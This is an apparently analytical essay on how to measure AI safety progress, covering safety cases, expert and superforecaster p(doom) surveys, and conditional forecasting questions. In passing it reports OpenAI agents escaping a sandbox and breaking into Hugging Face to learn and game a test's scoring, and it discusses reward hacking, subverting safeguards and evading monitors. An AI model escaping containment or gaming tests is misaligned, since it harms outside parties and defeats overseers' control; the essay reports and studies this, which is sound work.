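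The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), rejects the view that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the remaining work. He agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes, and he lists dishonesty, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task) and resistance to deliberate attack as unsolved. He also doubts that alignment depends on one clever idea that an automated researcher might find. In his view, it needs many rounds of experiments, which AI can speed up but not replace, and meanwhile companies will keep giving their models more important work. Leike also doesn't claim that the handover can happen today, but he and Barak differ over what the remaining work is like. If it consists mostly of ideas, an automated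 researcher could finish it quickly, but if it depends on experience with systems in use, the researcher will have to wait for that experience.

Another problem, raised by a reader commenting on Leike's post, is that copies of one model, or closely related models, are likely to make the same mistakes. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies that share a blind spot, all five will miss it in one case out of five, as often as a single reviewer would. Repeating an experiment, as Leike suggests, protects against bad luck but not against a shared error of judgement.

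The commenter argues that a supervisor cannot inspect a model's judgement as a separate step, so having humans read the work, as Leike could propose, would not be enough. A model that writes an analysis makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, too many for people to check. Using models from different companies to check the work would help to the extent that their errors differ, and so would planting problems with known answers among the real ones. A team that wanted to use Leike's target as an end point would need such checks, with pass marks fixed in advance, to show that its trust was based on more than not having noticed a mistake yet.

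### A risk that stays low

None of these end points guarantees that the danger won't return. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead sets the goal of existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. This includes risk from every source, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so humanity could solve alignment and still be far from existential security.

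Even a small risk adds up if it never goes away. If the chance of catastrophe is r every year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Risk each year | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At a constant risk of catastrophe of 0.1% a year, humanity has only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. That risk would seem safe to the people living with it, because they would have a 98% chance of getting through any 20 years without a catastrophe. Cutting the risk to 0.01% a year raises the chance of lasting 1,000 years to about 90%, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years is still only about 37%. At any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival falls toward zero as the period gets longer.

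The risk doesn't have to reach zero, though, as long as it keeps falling fast enough. If it starts at 0.1% a year and each year's risk is 1% smaller than the last, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. After one year, the risk is 0.099%, almost the same as in a world where it stays at 0.1% forever. Judging whether humanity is approaching existential security therefore requires knowing the trend in risk as well as its level.

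The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that judge their models one at a time. If each new generation carried a 1% risk of catastrophe and the industry released four generations a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years would be 67%. A company could truthfully report the same low risk for every release while the cumulative risk grew.

Carlsmith distrusts permanence as a goal because seeking it suggests to him an attempt to control the future too tightly. Some ways of stabilising the world, such as extensive central control, also frighten him in their own right. Ord's definition partly addresses this concern, because he counts a lasting global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so a regime that removed every other danger by abolishing freedom would not count as secure. But a tyranny might begin as an emergency measure that everyone expects to be temporary, and the risk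 of permanently losing freedom could then rise unnoticed while the risk of extinction fell.

### An argument instead of a number

Companies that must decide this month whether to train or release a model cannot wait for any of these end points. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long made such decisions using safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case supports only one use of a system, and its authors have to revise it if the system or the use changes.

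*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do great harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A weak model can have an excellent safety case unrelated to alignment. When its successor becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, the argument from inability fails, and the developer may have no safety case left even though its alignment research has advanced.

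Whoever reviews a safety case still has to decide how much risk is too much. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" interchangeably, which leaves the threshold inside the word "unacceptable". What the reviewer gains is a view of the steps that lead to the verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how this might work for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, which is close to what Leike wants to build. The developers would train the agent by debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. The case then rests on four claims:

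1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The work it does can tolerate some errors.

If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, she should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. The list of claims shows her which one needs more evidence, which she couldn't learn from the 81% alone. The sketch also identifies the open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became convincing. Such agreed lists of remaining work are rare, and this one covers only one method and one use.

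In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says his team ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The team identified nine pathways for a misaligned model to cause serious harm, and wrote a couple of pages on each arguing that the risk was low. Such a case can fail because of a tenth pathway that nobody thought of, which would belong in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

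OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

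Much of the proposal concerns who may object and when training must stop. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers are the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research executive, and each can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions numerical thresholds that would block a run if the model too often recognised that it was being tested, and notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

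Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks a company that really did all this would be far ahead of present practice, but that even the full list would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, which is also the main weakness of the nine pathways. He would count an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for tactical reasons. This rule would make the record more informative, since attempts are more common than disasters and reveal more about what the model is trying to do.

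OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. It also says that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI is in effect arguing that training can be safe enough even though alignment is unsolved.

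A company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety cases has an interest in the result, but outside assessors can reduce this problem if they have enough access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

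Safety cases can also serve as a rough measure of progress, if people record which uses a company can justify and on what grounds. Moving from "this model is safe in a sealed sandbox" to "this model is safe with access to our servers" is progress, provided the second case is as strong as the first and the model is at least as capable. A count of approved cases would be much less informative, because a company could raise it by writing more cases for easy uses or choosing lenient reviewers.

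### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

Most of these end points divide the future into disaster and everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a rule of thumb on this division. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He introduced it in 2002 and defended it again in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he warned that it was not an absolute principle. If the rule is sound, the probability of existential catastrophe is nearly all that anyone needs to know to make decisions about the long term, because the better choice is whichever one lowers that probability.

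The rule works best if futures without a catastrophe are all about equally good. The researcher Nate Soares defended something like this in 2022 for the special case of complete alignment, predicting that people who gave a superintelligence their ideal values would realise at least 95% of the future's potential. Alignment in the ordinary sense gives much less assurance of a good future, because an AI that tries to do what its users intend will also serve their bad purposes. Apart roughly estimated that a working solution would have only a 90% chance of leading to flourishing.

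A future can also go badly when no person or AI intends harm. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that even if researchers solved alignment in every useful sense, competition would push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because each handover helps whoever makes it. He and others call the result gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith would not count it as a loss of control, since people would be giving up power voluntarily and no AI would have gone rogue. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, wants people to stay in control and gives this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. If people handed everything over to obedient, well-meaning AI, the result would meet Carlsmith's standard for safety but not OpenAI's.

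The philosopher William MacAskill criticizes the division itself. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025) separates the chance that people survive from the value of the future if they do, measured as a share of the best they could achieve. In his illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best, so the expected value is 80% × 10% = 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

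The result depends on the 10%. MacAskill thinks a surviving civilisation could easily fall that far short, because the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors, such as how people treat digital minds and what they do with the resources of space. If there are five factors and people get each 60% right, the product is about 8%. If the factors add up instead, the same civilisation achieves 60% of what it could. The gain from perfecting the future then falls from 72 points to 32, while the gain from certain survival rises to 12. Perfecting the future still gains more, but by a factor of less than three instead of 36.

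A defender of maxipok can reply that the rule already covers the worst of these futures. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and a civilisation stuck forever at 8% has surely suffered one. But this reply makes the rule less clear, because someone has to decide whether being stuck at 30% or 50% is also drastic, and that decision will raise or lower p(doom) even though nothing in the world has changed. The rule would also treat a future just above the threshold the same as a far better one.

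Ord thinks humanity should secure its survival before working to improve its future. It should then take a long time to reflect on what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. Humanity may be able to correct other mistakes later, but only if it survives. MacAskill doubts that survivors will always have that chance, because the first people to control advanced AI could use it to lock in their institutions and values for a very long time. Evidence about how easily early decisions about AI can be reversed would help settle the disagreement. If they are easy to reverse, Ord's order of work is right. If they are hard to reverse, some of the work on a good future has to happen before anyone knows whether humanity will survive.

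The figure of 36 also measures only the size of two gaps, not how hard they are to close. A well-understood safety project might reduce the danger of extinction by a known amount, but nobody knows how to move the distant future from 10% to 11% of its potential, or how to tell whether they had. People also agree much more that extinction would be terrible than they do about what the best future would contain. Carlsmith takes this as a reason for modest aims. He writes that "It is not for us to solve the whole future", and would rather put people in a position to make later choices wisely, with help from safe AI.

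His advice still leaves forecasters to decide whether their p(doom) should include a stable dictatorship served by perfectly aligned AI.

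## Probabilities given by experts and forecasters

Anyone who surveys people about the probability of an AI catastrophe has to choose which outcomes count. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording rules out a temporary setback, but respondents still have to decide whether a lasting dictatorship that relies on AI would count. The question also gives no date by which the outcome would have to occur.

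### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Among the 1,321 who answered this question, the median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. The median answer to the same question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

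The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. A median can jump this way when many people choose round numbers. Suppose 51 out of 100 people answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%. If two people switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles while the mean rises by 0.1 percentage points.

The two rounds also questioned different people, so some of the change may reflect who replied. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could compare only known traits, and they didn't know how worried the non-respondents were. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on.

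The answers also predate the Hugging Face break-in by 19 months, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026. Opinion seems to have shifted since the survey. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said slower AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% said faster development would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But the newer survey asked a different question, so the size of the shift is unclear.

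### How wording and selection change the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for a version about AI advances in general. But losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods covers four versions, and the other three had medians of 5%. The share of people who gave at least 10% varied from 38% to 51%, depending on the version.

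Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when machines will match people. In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The organisers aren't sure why the dates are 56 years apart, since a machine that does every task better could presumably do every job.

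Some surveys also count much smaller harms as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. A headline saying that experts see more than a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years would be true, but many readers would take "catastrophe" to mean extinction.

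Results also differ when people are asked an open-ended question about what worries them. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of eventually ending humanity and still worry more about its effect on public debate this year.

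Who is asked matters at least as much as how the question is worded. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the audience having chosen to attend. The organisers had also added the condition that AI development continued "unimpeded". Smaller surveys of specialists have a similar problem. Commenters on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covers 44 people, wondered why the estimates were higher than those from similar groups. One explanation was that respondents knew the organiser thought the risk was high and may have wanted to please him.

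Journalists usually report individual estimates, which are even harder to compare. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, while Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they aren't representative. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time limit. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may not be more worried than Irving overall,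 because he may think that a slowdown is likely.

Agreement between surveys can also be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' 10% matches the human median from 2024 but adds no support to it, because the models had probably been trained on published expert polls.

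### Experts and superforecasters after a long debate

AI researchers know a lot about AI, but few have a record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, therefore compared experts with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks.

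Participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with members of their own group, then worked in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. Hadshar explains in a post written with the Institute that the organisers wanted to reward persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions.

The debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert finally gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. One explanation could be that the participants had too many other questions to discuss, since the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

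The Institute tested this with a smaller project, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work out why. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so the gap was even wider than in the tournament.

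| Group | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned experts in the smaller project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
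| Sceptics in the smaller project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the Institute asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. A reader who saw only the sceptics' 0.12% could wrongly conclude that they regard AI as harmless.

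Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, but 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute's shorter account, says superforecasters underestimated it by more. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given AI outcomes that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

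These misses are a reason to distrust the lowest estimates of catastrophe, to the extent that those estimates assumed AI would advance slowly. They don't show that the experts' 3% is right, because a model can do better than expected on a maths test without being any harder to control. The Institute found only a limited correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so picking the best forecasters would not resolve the disagreement. Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave much higher estimates. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety's members have spent longer on the question and know more about the technology, but warns that the two groups answered questions with different terms.

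The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and checks their answers as events unfold. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is more likely than extinction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of an article by the news agency, calls the panel the best attempt it knows of at forecasting AI. It says nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that a 10% probability within a decade is not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

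### What Dalrymple's change of mind means

David Dalrymple lowered his estimated probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Transformer reports that he assumed no further progress on alignment for the lower figure. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, and he was optimistic about using well-aligned weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

Dalrymple's estimate fell by 40 percentage points that January because he had learned that the problem looked easier than he had thought, not because the world had become that much safer. It looked easier partly because researchers had developed methods that make models behave well, and partly because of luck. Transformer reports that in the 2010s many people expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, which would have taught it little about human values. Developers instead trained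 models on huge amounts of human writing, mainly because this made them more capable, and the models also picked up an understanding of those values. The fall in Dalrymple's estimate doesn't show how much was due to alignment research and how much to luck.

A fall from 40% to 8% divides the odds of extinction by about eight, and a fall from 50% to 5% divides them by 19. By Bayes' theorem, his evidence must have been between about eight and 19 times as likely if humanity is going to survive as if it is going to die out. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing well-behaved models by now if humanity is going to survive. To justify even the smaller fall, the chance of seeing them if humanity is going to die out must have been below 12%.

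Other researchers doubt that well-behaved models are such strong evidence. Leike told Transformer that his field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, says that basic methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but that a lot will break down once models are far beyond human level. If the danger comes mainly from those later systems, today's models might behave well even in a world that is heading for catastrophe. Someone who expected good behavior in half of such worlds would consider it only 1.8 times as likely in worlds that avoid catastrophe, and should lower their probability of catastrophe from 45% to 31%.

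A commenter on *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy* likewise places most of the risk in the overwhelming superintelligences that may follow a few years after the first transformative systems. Another commenter thinks recent experience shows only that AI can help with alignment research and that people can control it for now. Dalrymple could reply that this is enough if each generation of models can help supervise the next. The disagreement is mainly about whether supervision will keep working as models surpass human ability, which nobody has yet been able to test.

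A probability can mean little without the assumptions behind it. Greenblatt has written that the world could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, which falls within Dalrymple's range. But Greenblatt's figure assumes international coordination and heavy investment in safety, while Dalrymple's assumes no further progress on alignment. Someone who held Greenblatt's view would campaign for a treaty, whereas Dalrymple's view might reasonably lead someone to work on something else. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

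Other people became more worried over much the same period. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains how his estimate rose from 3.38% in just over a year, a sixfold increase in the odds. The two decimal places suggest a precision that nobody has. Robins and Dalrymple both had access to the news about AI, yet Dalrymple became much calmer and Robins much more worried. Neither change can be used to measure how far alignment research advanced that year.

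### The dispute over p(doom)

Critics of the term p(doom) complain first that it has no fixed meaning. A person who gives extinction a 20% chance and AI takeover a 50% chance might say their p(doom) is about 45%, and a listener could take that as the chance that almost everyone dies. Defenders can answer by stating the event and the conditions. In one exchange on LessWrong, a participant gave a 7% chance that any human would be alive in a hundred years, rising to 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. A critic of p(doom) did not object to these estimates, because they included a date and showed that the participant blamed AI for nearly all the danger.

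Putting conditions on an estimate can also cause misunderstandings. Some people want to ask separately for the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present methods, to separate the difficulty of the problem from how wisely people will act. Others reply that developers will be using different methods by the time they build superintelligence, and that people will quote the answer as if it were an overall forecast. A good definition makes estimates easier to compare but doesn't make them accurate, since the AI Impacts results vary even between carefully written questions.

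Critics also worry that the number distracts from the problem. When a new experiment comes out, people online debate whether p(doom) should go up or down instead of discussing what the experiment showed about how models work. One critic draws a comparison with the board game go, where a good player thinks about which groups of stones are strong and which are under attack, and estimates the chance of winning from that. A defender replies that chess players need to know whether they are winning, because a player in a losing position should take more risks and complicate the game. He says he would work on different things if his p(doom) were below 20%, and that by asking for someone's number he can quickly find out which considerations they may have missed.

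Yudkowsky, whom many people associate with p(doom), has advised against using it. He suggests asking people for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, since the answer shows more about how they think the world works. In 2008 he had already written that "Numbers should come from numbers" and warned against inventing probabilities by non-numerical methods.

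His replacement leaves open who would carry out the policy, and because no policy can guarantee survival, the person answering still has to decide how small the remaining risk must be. One commenter compares it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. Another considers "What's your P(AI takeover)" a perfectly reasonable question. People working to prevent a takeover have to compare, for example, how much a safeguard would help if models secretly plot against their developers with how much it would help if they don't. They also have to consider whether the leading company has a few years' lead in which to be careful. Such comparisons need a rough probability for each of several situations, and an overall p(doom) is of little use for this.

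The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using any such estimate, however well defined. In a 2024 essay, they call these probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy" and describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past events, astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory, and forecasters can show that they have been right about comparable questions. Extinction from AI has no similar past events or tested theory to draw on, and forecasters have earned their records on very different questions.

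Track records are also a poor test of judgement about rare events. Suppose each of the 38 resolved tournament questions had concerned an event with a 1% chance of happening. There would have been a 68% chance that none of the events happened, and in that case a forecaster who had given each one a one-in-a-million chance would have scored slightly better than one who had correctly said 1%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove the predictions of doom wrong. A forecast of a 10% chance of doom within a decade does have a deadline, but humanity's survival past that deadline wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecaster already thought survival was the most likely outcome.

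A government that lets companies continue is treating the risk as acceptable, even if it refuses to use an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must act, and favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. This is good advice for modest measures such as reporting incidents, but it is less helpful for drastic ones such as an international halt to training, which may be justified at a risk of 20% but not at 0.12%. Someone has to decide which estimate is more believable, and the Institute's experiments suggest that debate won't settle the question.

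Policymakers can sometimes manage with a much rougher judgement. In a survey published in September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security professionals to compare the risk of an AI catastrophe with the most risk they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk at or above that limit. A person can reach this conclusion without knowing whether the risk is 5% or 50%, as long as they are confident that it is above their limit. Their judgement still depends on the same uncertain beliefs about AI as a numerical estimate does.

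Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who responded to an AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a reason to use the survey to measure what researchers believe, but a survey cannot measure the danger itself without separate evidence that those beliefs are accurate.

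### Events that would change forecasts

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe in 2100 may still agree on which earlier events to watch for. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed conditional questions to identify such events. A forecaster gives the probability of an earlier event, the probability of catastrophe if it happens, and the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't. A question is informative when its answer is likely to change the forecast of catastrophe substantially.

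Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. She gives a 10% chance to a serious attempt by an AI system to escape human control before 2030. An attempt would raise her estimate to 23%, and its absence would lower it to 3%. She also considers whether AI companies will double their revenue, which she thinks is a coin toss. Faster growth would raise her estimate to 6%, and slower growth would lower it to 4%. To compare the questions, she can square each possible change and average the results according to how likely each answer is:

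Escape attempt: 0.1 × 0.18² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0036

Revenue: 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.0001

By this measure the question about escape is 36 times as informative, even though she will probably learn only that nothing happened.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the conditional forecasts. According to the Institute, the average interview-based question with an answer due in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but the panel was small and made up only of superforecasters. Questions that seemed informative to them may seem less so to people who start from a much higher estimate of the risk.

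Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public answer some of these questions. The final question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Four others serve as earlier indicators: whether AI will take over administrative power from people before 2030, whether deep learning revenue will double every two years until 2030, whether anyone will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power, and whether there will be an AI catastrophe by 2050 that leads to an inadequate response.

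None of the four directly measures progress on alignment. Rising revenue mainly shows that AI is becoming more useful and widespread. The answer to the shutdown question could raise or lower a forecast, because a shutdown would mean both that a system had sought power and that people had noticed and stopped it in time. A year without a shutdown could mean that models had become safer or that nobody was checking them closely enough.

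The smaller project, with 22 participants, looked for questions whose answers would narrow the gap between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the participants expected even the best question to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

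People can also disagree about whether an indicator event has happened. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which looks like the kind of event that should worry the sceptics. But SMARTmania reports that they did so mainly to learn how a test was scored and to game it. Whether this resembles an attempt to avoid shutdown depends on how strictly a judge reads the question, so the question needs precise terms before the event occurs.

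Conditional questions would measure progress better if more of them were about alignment results. For instance, the Institute could ask how far the risk would fall if an independent team showed by 2030 that people could reliably catch planted errors in work too difficult for them to do themselves. Forecasters would record their answers before the attempt, and the team would then publish a result that others could check. If the attempt succeeded, pessimists and optimists could both count it as progress, even if they still disagreed about how much danger remained.

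## Probabilities calculated from models of the risk

A forecaster who calculates p(doom) from separate parts, instead of stating it as a single judgement, can work out how far it should fall when researchers make progress on one part. Apart tried this in 2022, starting from its London meeting's guess of 2037.

### Apart's race between two dates

Apart turned the guess into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which implies about a two-in-three chance that the solution arrives between 2027 and 2047. It then drew random dates from this curve and from Metaculus' forecast for a weak form of AGI. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws. Apart assumed that a solution would have a 90% chance of leading to human flourishing. For the danger without a solution, it used the mean p(doom) of 24 safety researchers, 28.73%. Reduced to a single step, the calculation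 is:

Chance of a working solution in time = 58.73% × 90% = 52.9%

Remaining p(doom) = 28.73% × (100% − 52.9%) = 13.5%

If the solution had only a 30% chance of coming first, the remaining risk would be about 21%. Raising that chance by ten points lowers the risk by about 2.6 points, while making the solution certain to work would lower it by only 1.7. A funder could use this comparison to choose between speeding up research and checking its results.

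Apart's own version repeats the sum for each year in which AGI might arrive. Its formula gives these results for three possible years:

| AGI arrives in | Chance of a solution by then | Remaining p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 24% | 22.5% |
| 2037 | 50% | 15.8% |
| 2050 | 90% | 5.4% |

A delay from 2030 to 2037 would lower the risk by almost seven points, because the model assumes that research continues at the same pace in the meantime. Apart chose the bell curve only as an illustration, and it oddly implies about a 7% chance that someone had solved alignment before 2022.

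A bigger problem is that Apart uses 28.73% as the risk in a world without a solution, but concedes in a footnote that many such estimates already take safety work into account. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 61% if nobody solves alignment in time and at zero if somebody does, and agrees with Apart that a working solution has a 52.9% chance of arriving in time. She will report a p(doom) of 28.7%, which already includes the chance of a solution. Apart's formula discounts her figure for that chance a second time and gives 13.5%, less than half her estimate.

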